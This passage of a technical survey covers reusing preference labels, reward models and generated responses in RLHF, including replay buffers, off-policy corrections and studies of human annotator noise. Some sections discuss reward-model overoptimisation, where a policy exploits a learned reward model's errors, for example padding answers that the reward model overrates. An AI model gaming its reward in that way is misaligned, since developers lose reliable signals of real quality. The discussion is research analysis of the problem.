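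Reusing a reward model works only if its scores remain valid for the new policy. *RewardBench 2* (2025) tested several reward models by using each to train Tulu 3, an 8-billion-parameter model, with PPO. Tulu 3 started with an average score of 54.1. DPO on the same preference data raised it to 60.3, and PPO with the best reward model raised it further. Results dropped significantly when the reward model was trained on a different set of prompts, and they dropped most when it was built on a different base model from the policy's. In that case, reward models with top scores on the benchmark often failed to help. A new model usually has a new base model, so carrying a reward model over to it is a serious risk.

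Ackermann and colleagues aim to update an old reward model without collecting new labels. Their method, off-policy corrected reward modelling, alternates between training the policy and retraining the reward model on the original pairs, with importance weights for the current policy. In their experiments, a Skywork reward model supplied the labels and judged the results. On Reddit summaries, a 1-billion-parameter policy won 73.6% of comparisons with reference summaries, averaged over three runs, against 62.9% for ordinary PPO. Gains on a chatbot task were smaller, at about 3 points for each of two models. When GPT-4.1 nano replaced Skywork in both roles, the method raised the win rate on summaries from 57.0% to 70.4%.

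The weights may account for little of the improvement. Raw weights vary enormously for long responses, so Ackermann and colleagues raise each one to the power 0.001. This turns the weight of 28 in the earlier example into 1.003 and even a weight of $10^{43}$ into only 1.10, so the pairs count almost equally.

The method also changes the KL penalty to measure distance from the latest policy at each stage, instead of from the original policy. In a single-run test, ordinary PPO had a win rate of 59.6%, PPO with the new penalty 67.5%, and the full method 68.6% after one retraining of the reward model and 71.7% after two. Most of the gain came from the penalty. The test did not include a version that retrains the reward model with equal weights, so it does not show how much the correction itself adds.

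Importance weights also require the probability that the old policy gave each response. A developer that kept the old model can compute this probability, but doing so is much harder for a public dataset such as UltraFeedback, which mixes responses from many models. DIAL, a method from *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025), instead adapts the old reward model to samples of the current policy's responses as PPO runs. This sped up training and led to a higher true reward than leaving the reward model unchanged.

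If several old reward models are available, some may suit the new policy better than others. *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?* (2025) proposes an algorithm that chooses among the policies these models lead to by estimating how good each policy is. The algorithm's practical version compares win rates, which are easier to estimate than average reward.

### New responses to old prompts

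Replacing only the responses tests whether their origin matters. In *SIMPLEMIX*, Li and Khashabi (2025) used DPO to train two 8-billion-parameter Llama models on prompts from two public datasets, UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2. They compared the datasets' original responses, new responses from the starting model, and an equal mixture of the two. Each method used the same number of pairs. A Skywork reward model labelled all of them, so the experiment tests reuse of the old responses but not the old labels. The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

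| Starting model and dataset | Original responses | Model's own responses | Equal mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3, UltraFeedback | 14.2% | 15.2% | 20.6% |
| Tulu 3, HelpSteer2 | 14.7% | 15.3% | 21.1% |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct, UltraFeedback | 27.9% | 27.3% | 29.4% |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct, HelpSteer2 | 24.8% | 25.1% | 29.1% |

On average, fresh responses alone were hardly better than the original ones, but the difference varied by task. With Llama 3.1 Instruct, the model's own responses gave win rates 5.7 points higher on maths and 7.0 higher on coding, but about 3 points lower on creative writing and personal recommendations. These tasks are small subsets of a benchmark with 805 prompts, so the exact differences are uncertain.

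*CroCo* found a much larger advantage for a model's own responses. This may be because UltraFeedback's responses come from many models, some of them strong, while *CroCo* used a single small model.

Prompts can also become outdated. Nie and colleagues trained the same model twice with reinforcement learning, once on prompts from conversations with the latest version and once on prompts from earlier versions. In a test on live users, the newer prompts raised engagement depth (how much active users engage) by 10.6% and engagement breadth (how regularly people engage at all) by 1.6%. Prompts in this system include the conversation so far, so old prompts contain the old model's replies. Prompts that consist of a single question may stay useful for longer.

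### Combining old pairs with new ones

The equal mixture did best in all four of Li and Khashabi's comparisons. Because the number of pairs was fixed, the advantage cannot come from more data. They also tested HyPO, a method by Song and colleagues that runs DPO on the original pairs and uses unlabelled responses from the current policy to estimate the KL penalty. HyPO raised Tulu 3's win rate on UltraFeedback from 14.2% to 18.1% but left Llama 3.1 Instruct's unchanged at 27.9%. Fresh responses may therefore provide some of their benefit without being labelled.

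Results also depend on how the model's own responses are combined with those from other models. In *AIR* (2025), pairs with one response from each source, either of which could be preferred, scored 1.38 points higher than pairs from other models only and 2.56 points higher than pairs from the model alone. In *InCo-DPO* (2025), always making a stronger model's response the preferred one did worse than using only the model's own responses.

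*InCo-DPO*'s explanation is that this rule sometimes rejects the better response, but the researchers had removed pairs in which the stronger model's response got the lower reward. The problem Curci and colleagues identified, that style alone can predict the label, seems more likely.

Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Hybrid Preference Optimization for Alignment*, worked out how many new labels old pairs could save in theory. Their algorithm adds a sample of old pairs to each update of XPO, the optimistic version of DPO by Xie and colleagues. If $d$ features describe the responses and the old pairs leave $d_{\text{hyb}}$ directions among them poorly covered, the number of new labels needed grows as

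$$\frac{d\cdot d_{\text{hyb}}}{\varepsilon^2}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the permitted error. Without old pairs, no algorithm can do better than $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ on every problem. With 100 features of which ten are poorly covered, old pairs would cut the requirement tenfold. They need not contain any good responses, because comparisons between poor ones also reveal what the features are worth.

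The proof is weaker than this comparison suggests because the hybrid bound keeps XPO's exponential factor, which is about 55 for a reward range of 1, while the limit for purely online learning has no such factor. Leaving other constants aside, the proof guarantees a saving only if the old pairs cover all but about one direction in 55. In a simulation with 500 possible responses and 100 features, Bose and colleagues' method started from 500 old pairs and came closer to the best policy than purely online methods that used the same total number of labels. They did not test it on a language model.

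### Keeping or discarding earlier rounds

Developers that collect feedback periodically must decide after every round whether to reuse the pairs collected from earlier versions of the model. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) simulated four rounds, each with labels for responses to 1,000 prompts. The policy had 410 million parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter reward model served as the annotator. Training the proxy reward model on all the rounds together gave the highest true reward. When the dataset was kept the same size as a single round, a mixture of old and new pairs did only slightly better than the newest pairs alone.

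Pooling therefore helped mostly by providing more data, and an old pair was about as useful as a new one. This may depend on the policy restarting from the same initial model in every round, as it did both in these comparisons and in the work of Bai and colleagues. Early in each round, the policy wrote responses much like those in the oldest pairs. A new base model might write different responses, which could make the old pairs less useful.

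Keeping old reward models was less useful than keeping old labels. With reward models of 70 million parameters, averaging the scores of the models from every round worked no better than using the newest model alone. With 160 million parameters, averaging worked almost as well as pooling the data by the fourth round.

Nie and colleagues at Meta add each new batch of human preferences to the reward model's training data and keep the earlier batches. The December reward model was slightly more accurate on the September batch than the September model was, so adding later labels did not make it worse on the older ones. However, every reward model in the comparison was trained on its newest batch and all earlier ones, so the results don't show whether the newest batch alone would have been enough.

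For each new model, Meta's developers use recent conversations to regenerate most of the example responses for supervised training, and keep those that the reward model scores highly. They also keep the preference data from Llama 3.1, the model they started from, to preserve its general abilities.

*Thomson* (2026) describes a developer that reused little more than the prompts from existing datasets. To restore abilities that earlier training had weakened, the developer took maths, safety, science and multilingual prompts from the public Nemotron datasets. Several open models wrote new responses, and an AI judge compared them using the original answer as a guide. The best response became the preferred one, and the second best became the rejected one, unless the model being trained ranked third or lower, in which case its response was used as the rejected one.

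### When old labels still pay

Experiments support reusing old labels in two situations. Adding old pairs to fresh ones improves a reward model, at least when the annotator is simulated and the policy restarts from the same model each time. Old pairs can also improve a policy without any fresh labels, if the old preferred responses are still better than the new model's in some specific respect and the training method avoids copying their other features. Dhaipule and colleagues point out that a new model that is already better in every respect can't learn anything from the old pairs. If the old preferred responses are better throughout, they recommend training methods that imitate those responses.

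Other conditions for reuse are plausible but untested. Nie and colleagues attribute how well their batches combined to stable labelling guidelines, but they did not test what happens when the guidelines change. Labels about danger may also stay useful longer than labels about style, because instructions for making a poison remain dangerous however good the next model is.

Before reusing old preference data, a developer could have annotators label 400 pairs of responses from the new model and measure how accurately the old reward model predicts their choices. At Lambert's price of a dollar or more per comparison, this would cost at least $400, which would probably be worth spending. If the accuracy were near 70%, its standard error would be about 2.3 points. Accuracy close to 50% would be a clear reason to buy new labels, but high accuracy would be weaker evidence for reuse, since *RewardBench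 2* found that an accurate reward model can still train a policy badly.

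## Reusing generated responses during training

During reinforcement learning, the policy generates many responses, and most methods discard each one after a few updates. Reusing these responses saves compute rather than human labels, because a reward model or a program has already scored them. Most experiments on reuse use maths or code problems with checkable answers, so they provide only indirect evidence about training on human preferences.

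### Why generation takes most of the time

A language model generates a response one token at a time, and each token needs another pass through the network. When the trainer updates the policy, it already has the whole response and can process all the tokens in parallel. Generation can therefore take around 80% of total training time, according to *ReFlow* (Tian, Su and colleagues, 2026). Uneven response lengths make generation even slower. Lambert notes that one very long response can leave most of the processors idle until it finishes.

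The most common method in these experiments, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), also needs several responses to every prompt. It gives each response an advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If one of eight responses is correct (reward 1) and the rest are wrong (reward 0), the correct one has an advantage of 2.65 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.38. If all eight get the same reward, every advantage is 0 and the policy learns nothing from them.

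Asynchronous training reduces waiting by having some processors generate responses while others update the policy. The policy then trains on stale responses, which were generated by an earlier version of it. Like reuse, this raises the problem of training on off-policy data, even if each response is used only once.

That problem is the main reason developers discard responses so quickly. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) lists off-policy actor-critic training among techniques that are well established elsewhere in reinforcement learning but largely unexplored for language models.

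### How clipping limits the damage

A developer can reuse responses by making several updates on each fresh batch, or by storing them in a replay buffer and mixing them into later batches. Most methods of both kinds clip the importance weight $w$ of each token. PPO and GRPO do this by maximising the smaller of

$$wA\quad\text{and}\quad\mathrm{clip}(w,\,0.8,\,1.2)\,A$$

where $A$ is the advantage. Suppose a token had a probability of 10% when the policy wrote it, and later updates have changed this to 15% or 5%.

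| Probability now | Weight | Advantage | $wA$ | Clipped value | Effect of the token on the update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.2 | None |
| 15% | 1.5 | −1 | −1.5 | −1.2 | Pushes the probability down, at 1.5 times normal strength |
| 5% | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | Pushes the probability up, at half strength |
| 5% | 0.5 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.8 | None |

In the first and last rows, the clipped value is the smaller one. It stays constant when the policy changes slightly, so the token has no effect on the update. This stops a stale response from pushing the policy further in a direction it has already moved. Clipping doesn't limit the second row, where a negative advantage would be multiplied by 50 if the token's probability had risen from 1% to 50%.

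A few such weights can dominate an update. The effective sample size, $(\sum w)^2/\sum w^2$, measures how many equally weighted responses would be as informative. With 63 responses of weight 1 and one of weight 50, it is about 5. In *Stable Asynchrony*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that a collapse in effective sample size reliably predicts noisy updates. Their method lowers the learning rate when the effective sample size falls, and training remained stable with responses 128 steps out of date.

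Clipping also has no effect on the first update on a fresh batch, when every weight is 1. Ritter, Oertell and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL*, point out that if this update is too large, clipping can't move the policy back afterwards.

### Repetition and staleness in 2024

Tajwar and colleagues tested repeated use and staleness separately. In one experiment, they trained a reward model to favour short responses and used PPO to shorten the policy's output. Making eight updates on each response worked about as well as making one. To test staleness, they used each response only once, but generated up to 256 at a time and trained on 64 per update. Larger batches slowed learning, although even the last responses used from a batch of 256 were only three updates old.

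Tajwar and colleagues credit clipping for PPO's tolerance of repeated updates on the same responses. Training on the best of several responses, which does not use clipping, improved with two updates per response but got worse with many more. Clipping cannot fully explain the difference, since PPO also used it in the test where stale responses did harm. Staleness mattered little when the reference model already often produced the desired kind of response.

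### Replay buffers with age limits

Replay buffers reuse older responses than repeated updates do, so most recent designs limit how old a stored response can be. In *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO*, Yoo, Park and colleagues (2026) delete any response more than ten training steps old. Each update uses the whole fresh batch plus half as many stored responses.

The buffer samples each response with probability proportional to the square root of its advantage's size, so it favours responses with large advantages, positive or negative. If only one answer in a group of eight is correct, its advantage is 2.65, and it is 1.6 times as likely to be sampled as an answer from an evenly split group, where every advantage is 1 or −1. The policy therefore trains more often on rare successes.

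Yoo and colleagues trained three Qwen3 models on maths problems. Average accuracy on five benchmarks was higher than with GRPO by 0.61 points for the 0.6-billion-parameter model, 0.60 for the 1.7-billion one and 1.66 for the 4-billion one. The largest gain is the least certain, because that model's results had a standard deviation of 2.25 points between runs. When the researchers instead drew whole batches from a pool of fresh and stored responses, the 4-billion model did worse than with GRPO. The version that improved accuracy generates as many fresh responses per update as GRPO does, so it doesn't reduce generation.

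As an alternative to a strict age limit, *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a buffer in which a response's priority decays with age and the lowest-priority response is evicted first. Updating the priorities of 100,000 entries takes 50 to 100 milliseconds on an ordinary processor while the GPUs are training, so it adds almost no training time.

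Wan, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Buffer Matters* that most replay methods neglect policy stability. The buffer mixes responses from different versions of the policy, which adds noise. Their method reuses responses only from the three most recent steps, and only to fill a batch that has too few useful new ones. A second buffer stores prompts that the policy nearly always failed. The current policy periodically retries them, and the trainer uses the new responses if the success rate has improved.

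Across maths, planning and visual geometry, this method improved on GRPO by 12.5% on average. But the second buffer reuses prompts and generates new responses to them, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from reusing old responses. *ExGRPO* (Zhan et al., 2026) also prioritises stored responses, and reports average gains over on-policy training of 3.5 points on maths and 7.6 on general benchmarks.

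### Training methods built for stale responses

Ritter and colleagues replaced GRPO's objective with one that does not require fresh responses. Like DPO, their method, OAPL, starts from the known solution to the KL-penalised problem, but its reference is the version of the policy that generated the responses, $\pi_{\text{gen}}$. For each response it minimises

$$\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{gen}}(y\mid x)}-\big(r(x,y)-\hat V(x)\big)\right)^2\qquad\hat V(x)=\beta\log\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}e^{r(x,y_i)/\beta}$$

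where $G$ is the number of responses to the prompt. With one correct response in eight and $\beta=1$, $\hat V$ is 0.19. The loss reaches zero when the policy has made the correct response 2.24 times as probable as before and each wrong one 0.82 times as probable. If an update overshoots these targets, the loss pulls the policy back, which clipping cannot do.

On three maths competitions, OAPL did better than GRPO with importance weights. Each maths result averages the best accuracy from each of three runs, which makes both methods look better than they would at a stopping point fixed in advance. On a coding benchmark, OAPL matched DeepCoder, a public model trained with a modified GRPO, after generating about a third as many responses. DeepCoder was an existing model, so other differences in training may account for some of this reduction. In the coding experiments, the policy was at times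 400 updates ahead of the version generating the responses.

GRPO can tolerate some delay between generating responses and training on them. *Revisiting Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2025) found that an off-policy version performed as well as the standard one or better, and reduced the overhead of sending new weights to the processors that generate responses. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) describes a far more extreme schedule of only four rounds of generation, each followed by 1,024 updates. To keep training stable, its method excludes some responses with negative advantages, which clipping can leave with unlimited weight.

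### When replay saves time

Replay saves time only if stored responses replace fresh ones. Suppose an update takes ten minutes, eight for generation and two for training. Adding half as many stored responses to the fresh batch lengthens the update to 11 minutes, while replacing half the fresh responses with stored ones shortens it to six. Replacement then saves time overall as long as the policy needs fewer than 1.67 times as many updates to reach the same quality.

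*RePO* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) trained on stored responses as well as newly generated ones, which improved accuracy but lengthened training by about 15%. The table gives the results for Qwen3-1.7B on seven maths benchmarks.

| Responses per prompt | Average accuracy | Relative training time |
|---|---|---|
| 4 fresh | 21.1% | 1.00 |
| 4 fresh, 4 stored | 25.9% | 1.15 |
| 8 fresh | 39.5% | 2.02 |
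| 8 fresh, 8 stored | 43.6% | 2.30 |

Adding four fresh responses helped far more than adding four stored ones, but it doubled the training time. Replay ran only in the last of three passes through the data, so if the timings cover all three, it made that pass about 45% longer. Part of replay's benefit came from restoring a learning signal on prompts where all the fresh responses got the same reward. With eight fresh responses, replay raised the share of updates with any learning signal from 31% to 46%.

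Results depended heavily on which stored responses were reused. In a separate comparison on the same model, the score was 38.4% without replay, 35.4% with randomly chosen responses, and 43.6% with the highest-reward responses. Li and colleagues' largest reported gain, 18.4 points on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, is due in large part to a weak baseline. The baseline, GRPO, scored 17.4%, while a variant called Dr. GRPO scored 30.9% and gained only 1.3 points from replay.

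ReFlow, the system built by Tian and colleagues, fills a training batch with stored responses when too few new ones are ready, so that the trainer doesn't have to wait. Stored responses can make up at most half the batch, and each counts half as much as a new one, so they supply at most about a third of the total weight. All responses must come from the latest version of the policy or the one before. These limits seem necessary, since reusing a fixed share of the previous step's responses slowed learning and led to a worse final model.

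On maths problems, ReFlow processed 1.19 to 2.06 times as many tokens per second as the systems it was compared with. The advantage was smallest for the largest model, with 32 billion parameters, at 1.19 to 1.57 times. This measure overstates the benefit of replay because it counts reused tokens as if they were new. Plots of reward against elapsed time are better evidence, and in these ReFlow reached similar rewards substantially sooner. But the rewards were measured on the training problems, so they don't show whether the models did equally well on new ones.

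Replay helps most when the trainer would otherwise sit idle waiting for responses. With an 8-billion-parameter model on 32 GPUs, an existing asynchronous system left the trainer idle 55.8% of the time, and ReFlow, which uses replay, cut this to 15.5%. But ReFlow also moves processors between generation and training during the run, and Tian and colleagues do not test it without replay, so replay's share of the speedup is unknown.

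*Efficient RL Training for LLMs with Experience Replay* likewise finds that using only fresh responses is wasteful when generating them takes a lot of compute. How much replay is worthwhile depends on the compute needed for generation, the noise from stale responses and the loss of variety from reusing the same responses.

### Reuse with a learned reward model

Reusing responses could compound the mistakes of a learned reward model, whereas a correct maths answer stays correct however many times the policy trains on it. If the reward model overrates a padded answer, each reuse rewards the padding again. A buffer that favours high rewards, like the one that worked best for Li and colleagues on Qwen3-1.7B, would tend to select these overrated answers.

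In *Asynchronous RLHF*, Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of training on stale responses with a learned reward model. They used a 6.7-billion-parameter gold model to label pairs of Reddit summaries and trained a smaller proxy reward model on the labels. The policy generated between 1 and 64 batches of responses at a time, then trained on them one after another. At 64 batches, 256 updates used only four rounds of generation.

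With PPO, the win rate according to the gold model fell as the responses became staler, though generating two batches at a time was almost as good as generating one. Policies at the same distance from the starting model had similar win rates however stale their data was, so staleness evidently slowed training without making overoptimisation worse at a given distance. These results are encouraging for asynchronous training, but they provide little evidence about replay because each response was used only once.

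Online DPO was the most robust to stale responses and the only method that learned a reasonable amount when 64 batches were generated at a time. Larger policies were also more robust, but larger reward models made no difference. In a full-scale test, Noukhovitch and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter chatbot about 40% faster asynchronously, with the same final quality according to GPT-4.

*Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony* extends replay to preference tuning and to automated red-teaming, which searches for prompts that make a model misbehave. It uses a buffer that favours recent and high-reward responses, and reports training at least four times as fast. Overoptimisation is still possible even when training is faster and scores are better.

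Tajwar and colleagues tested repeated updates with a learned reward model and measured the true objective, which was length. But length is much easier to learn than human preferences, so the reward model had fewer errors for the policy to exploit. No published experiment appears to have isolated the effect of replay on overoptimisation with realistic preferences. Such an experiment could keep the number of generated responses fixed, vary how often the policy trains on each one, and compare the proxy's scores with those of a gold model or human annotators.

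## Studies with human annotators

Most researchers measure label savings with simulated annotators because human annotators cost too much. Lin and colleagues, for example, used a reward model as the annotator to avoid paying for new human labels in every round of ActiveDPO. People have supplied millions of comparisons for training, but very few experiments have used human annotators to compare methods of choosing pairs. Most of the human evidence comes from data-collection projects and experiments that reuse stored labels.

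### Weekly rounds at Anthropic

In an early large project, Bai and colleagues (2022) collected comparisons in repeated rounds. Crowdworkers chatted with a 52-billion-parameter model and picked the more helpful of two responses at each turn. Roughly 20 workers produced about 80% of the data.

The first 44,000 helpfulness comparisons covered responses from the starting model. Another 52,000 covered responses that a reward model had picked as the best of several, usually 16. The last 22,000 covered responses from policies trained with reinforcement learning, which the researchers replaced about once a week for five weeks. As the responses improved, the final reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons fell from 74% for the first group to 70% for the second and 67% for the third.

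Crowdworkers preferred the policy from the weekly rounds to earlier ones, but it had also trained on about 20% more data with better settings. Bai and colleagues controlled for these differences by training one policy on the 44,000 first-stage comparisons and another on the same number of comparisons drawn equally from all three stages, with the same settings. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained on data from all three stages.

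This is good evidence from human judges that comparisons of newer responses are more useful. We can't calculate a label efficiency from it, because without a larger first-stage dataset we don't know how many old comparisons would have matched the mixture. The mixture also included the best-of-16 data, so the weekly updates may explain only part of the improvement. The crowdworkers probably also got better during the project, which would have made the later labels more accurate.

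The question annotators answered also affected the result. In a separate task, crowdworkers tried to provoke harmful behaviour and picked the more harmful response, which produced another 42,000 comparisons in the first stage. These comparisons taught the model what to avoid but included few skilful replies to dangerous requests. When the researchers instead asked for the less harmful response, some crowdworkers made mistakes because they found it confusing to provoke harm while rewarding harmlessness.

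### How often people agree

Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers agreed on 63% of about 320 pairs of responses, a rate Bai and colleagues called poor compared with similar projects. Their largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did.

People also disagree with themselves. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chatbots should use what they remember about a user, had ten people repeat 75 comparisons after three days. They preferred the same response 68.0% of the time. This rose to 73.9% when they had first called the response much better and fell to 58.6% when they had called it slightly better, though with so few comparisons the difference could be due to chance. The scale also allowed ties, so some people may have switched to "about the same" instead of reversing their choice.

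If a person picks their usual favourite in a pair with probability $p$ each time, and their answers are independent, two answers to the same pair agree with probability $p^2+(1-p)^2$. If all pairs are equally difficult, 68% agreement corresponds to $p = 80\%$.

Some simulators are at least this noisy, including the one Dwaracherla and colleagues used. The larger concern is that human errors may follow patterns that simulated errors do not.

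Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for inconsistent ratings in two datasets that used a scale from 0 to 100. One annotator rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another rated a request to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 for harm, and rated an equivalent request in different words 0. Across three pairs of equivalent prompts, 16.7% of annotators' paired ratings differed by more than 30 points.

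Less consistent annotators gave harm ratings that were 13 points lower on average. Removing them changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that these errors don't cancel out. Part of the pattern may come from the scale, because someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ratings are also less stable than comparisons, since a person who rates more harshly on some days than others may still rank two responses in the same order.

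### What a noisy label costs

Suppose a developer asks several annotators to compare the same two responses and accepts the majority choice. If each label is right with probability $p$, the number of labels needed for the majority to be right 95% of the time is roughly

$$n\approx\frac{1.645^2\;p(1-p)}{(p-\tfrac12)^2}$$

The table gives the number more exactly where it is small.

| Chance that each label is right | Labels needed |
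|---|---|
| 90% | 3 |
| 80% | 7 |
| 75% | 9 |
| 60% | about 65 |
| 55% | about 270 |

If annotators who are right 75% of the time when attentive get tired and answer half the questions at random, each label is right 62.5% of the time, and the developer needs 41 labels instead of 9. In general, if a fraction $f$ of answers are random, the distance between $p$ and 50% is multiplied by $1-f$. For close pairs, the number of labels needed grows by a factor of about $1/(1-f)^2$.

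Annotator fatigue could cancel the benefit of active selection. If a selection rule needs a quarter as many labels as random selection in simulation, it loses its entire advantage when people answer at random on half of the pairs it selects but stay attentive on ordinary pairs. Simulations miss this effect because simulated annotators don't get tired.

Bias is worse than random noise because extra labels make the wrong answer look more certain. If a shorter response is better but only 45% of annotators choose it, a majority vote among 65 annotators will favor the longer one about 79% of the time. Bai and colleagues noticed that crowdworkers often preferred responses containing web links that didn't work. Simulated annotators can share people's biases, as those in *AlpacaFarm* did for long answers and lists. If a simulator with these biases also grades the final policy, it will give long answers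 and lists higher scores even when they are no better.

### Time and price

Liu and colleagues report that each comparison for Skywork-Reward-V2 took between 10 seconds and 5 minutes and cost an estimated 10 to 70 cents, less than Lambert's figure of a dollar or more. Fewer than 20 annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 comparisons a week for about nine months. Some were researchers who labelled without extra pay, which may have kept the cost down.

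Annotators take longer to make difficult comparisons. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), they needed an average of 419 seconds to choose between two long responses to a deliberately challenging query, and only 455 seconds when they also marked the passages they liked and disliked. Each annotation then yielded an average of 10.4 training pairs instead of one. All but one of these were synthetic pairs built from the disliked passages, so, like comparisons derived from a ranking, they are not independent judgements.

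At 419 seconds per pair, one person would need more than seven hours to label the batch of 64 pairs that Asghari and colleagues use between updates. Sixty-four people working at once would need about seven minutes. At that rate, collecting 20,000 labels would take the team about 36 hours of waiting and 2,300 hours of paid work. Collecting labels online from people is therefore possible, but it requires a large team available at the same time.

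### Active selection with real people

Experiments in which people answered questions chosen by an algorithm are small, and the clearest examples come from robotics. *Asking Easy Questions* (2019) recruited 15 people for simulated tasks and 12 for a real robot, and compared one active rule for choosing questions with another. In *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* (2022), people compared short clips of robot movement. The two clips often looked identical to them in the pairs on which an ensemble of reward models disagreed most, so the researchers added a button for skipping hard questions and used more random pairs.

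Annotators can be expected to have some difficulty when a rule picks the pairs whose predicted preference is closest to 50/50. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that these comparisons have the most random answers and are the hardest for people. Selecting pairs by ensemble disagreement should avoid this by separating noise from lack of knowledge. The robotics result suggests that it doesn't always work, perhaps because an ensemble can disagree strongly about a difference that people can't see.

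In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, Zhou and Biyik (2026) tested the same methods with simulated and human labels. They trained reward models for 12 simulated movement tasks, using 60 selected comparisons per task. Three of the five active methods clearly beat their random versions with simulated labels, about 5% to 15% of which were wrong, but none did with stored labels from crowdworkers.

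This is the most direct evidence against trusting savings measured in simulation, but it is not conclusive. Every method, including those that selected pairs at random, predicted the crowdworkers' choices poorly. Zhou and Biyik suspect that the workers had conflicting preferences, which none of the methods could represent. The tasks also did not involve language.

Some text experiments also replay stored human labels. The algorithm picks a pair from an existing dataset and receives the label that a person gave it earlier. Using replay on real preference datasets, Zhao and Jun report savings over existing methods. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) uses the same design to train a hate-speech classifier, revealing 50 stored labels in each of ten rounds. Replay captures real disagreement between people, but it cannot supply labels for new responses from a changing policy or show how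 annotators cope with many hard pairs in a row.

No published experiment appears to have compared active and random selection for a language model by having people label new pairs as the algorithm chose them. The tenfold and sixfold savings in earlier sections are therefore untested with human annotators. At a dollar per comparison, a trial with 5,000 labels for each method would cost about 10,000 dollars, so price alone doesn't explain the apparent lack of such trials. The large-gap rules that Melikidze and colleagues favoured might retain more of their benefit with human annotators than uncertainty-based rules would, since people should find it easier to choose between a good response and a poor one.

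### AI labels compared with human labels

Liu and colleagues found that labels from an AI judge added little, although an AI judge can label far more pairs than people can for the same money. They started with a reward model trained on at most 80,000 pairs and added pairs checked by either language models or people. Checking by people raised the average benchmark score by 2.3 points, while checking by language models alone raised it by 0.1. Showing the language models similar examples with human labels improved their result by 0.9 points.

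The annotators in that test had help, whereas some in a second experiment saw only the conversation and the two responses. Their labels raised the score by 0.4 points, which is within the 0.6-point difference that the choice of pairs alone could produce. The gain rose to 1.1 points when annotators had notes on the task and on what a good answer needed, and to 3.2 when they could also use search engines and language models. The advantage of human labels over AI labels therefore came mostly from annotators' use of these tools.

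Liu and colleagues also relabelled their human-verified pairs in several ways and measured agreement with the original labels.

| Who relabelled the pairs | Objective questions | Subjective questions |
|---|---|---|
| Language models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without AI tools | 81% | 76% |
| Language models with human guidance | 87% | 77% |
| The same, with similar labelled examples | 93% | 84% |

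The original annotators had used language models themselves, which probably favours the last two rows. Even so, language models alone did worst, especially on subjective questions.

Lee and colleagues found the opposite on a smaller scale. Where their similarity scores disagreed with human labels, models trained on the scores did better. However, their benchmarks include AlpacaEval and MT-Bench, which use AI judges that may share the preferences of the AI model used to produce the scores.

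### Sending selected pairs to people

A developer can also let an AI model label everything and pay people to correct its likely mistakes. *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) has GPT-4o label every pair, then trains a reward model on those labels and ranks the pairs by margin. A large positive margin suggests the label is right. The method automatically reverses the labels with the most negative margins and sends people the pairs ranked just above those. It then trains a new reward model on the human labels, each repeated four times, and the AI labels that look most reliable. After several rounds, the reward model relabels the whole dataset.

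People labelled 6% of the pairs in Anthropic's dialogue dataset and 7% of those in a set of Reddit summaries. The table gives the win rates of the resulting DPO policies over a model trained only on example responses, as judged by Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| Labels | Dialogues | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with the same number of random human labels | 52.5% | 59.8% |
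| RLTHF | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| All human labels, after cleaning | 55.7% | 60.2% |
| All human labels, as collected | 51.0% | 59.4% |

The "human" labels in this experiment were partly determined by a model. Xu and colleagues trained a reward model on all the stored human labels, then reversed the 25% of dialogue labels and 20% of summary labels that it disagreed with. They treated the cleaned labels as correct throughout, and used them in place of annotators' answers for the pairs that RLTHF selected for human labeling. Such labels are unusually easy for another reward model to learn, which may be why RLTHF's reward model reached 89.6% accuracy on the dialogues, far above the roughly 72% that Bai and colleagues' formula gives for 80,000 raw comparisons. The cleaning also used all the human labels that RLTHF is supposed to avoid collecting.

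It is also unclear how much the choice of pairs contributed. In a test that started from GPT-4o mini's labels, the full method raised accuracy on the dialogues from 75.0% to 87.7%. Without repeating the human labels and filtering the AI ones, it reached only 75.8%, even though people still labelled the pairs whose AI labels were most likely to be wrong. Xu and colleagues don't report using both steps when people label randomly chosen pairs, so these steps may explain much of the advantage over random selection.

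The largest claimed reduction comes from a Google Research (2025) report on identifying unsafe advertisements. The method concentrates expert labels on examples near the boundary between categories, where the model performs poorly. According to a summary by joejoe1313 (2025), *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels*, the method replaced about 100,000 crowdsourced labels with 250 to 450 expert labels, collected over five or six rounds. A 3.25-billion-parameter model's agreement with experts rose by 55% to 65%.

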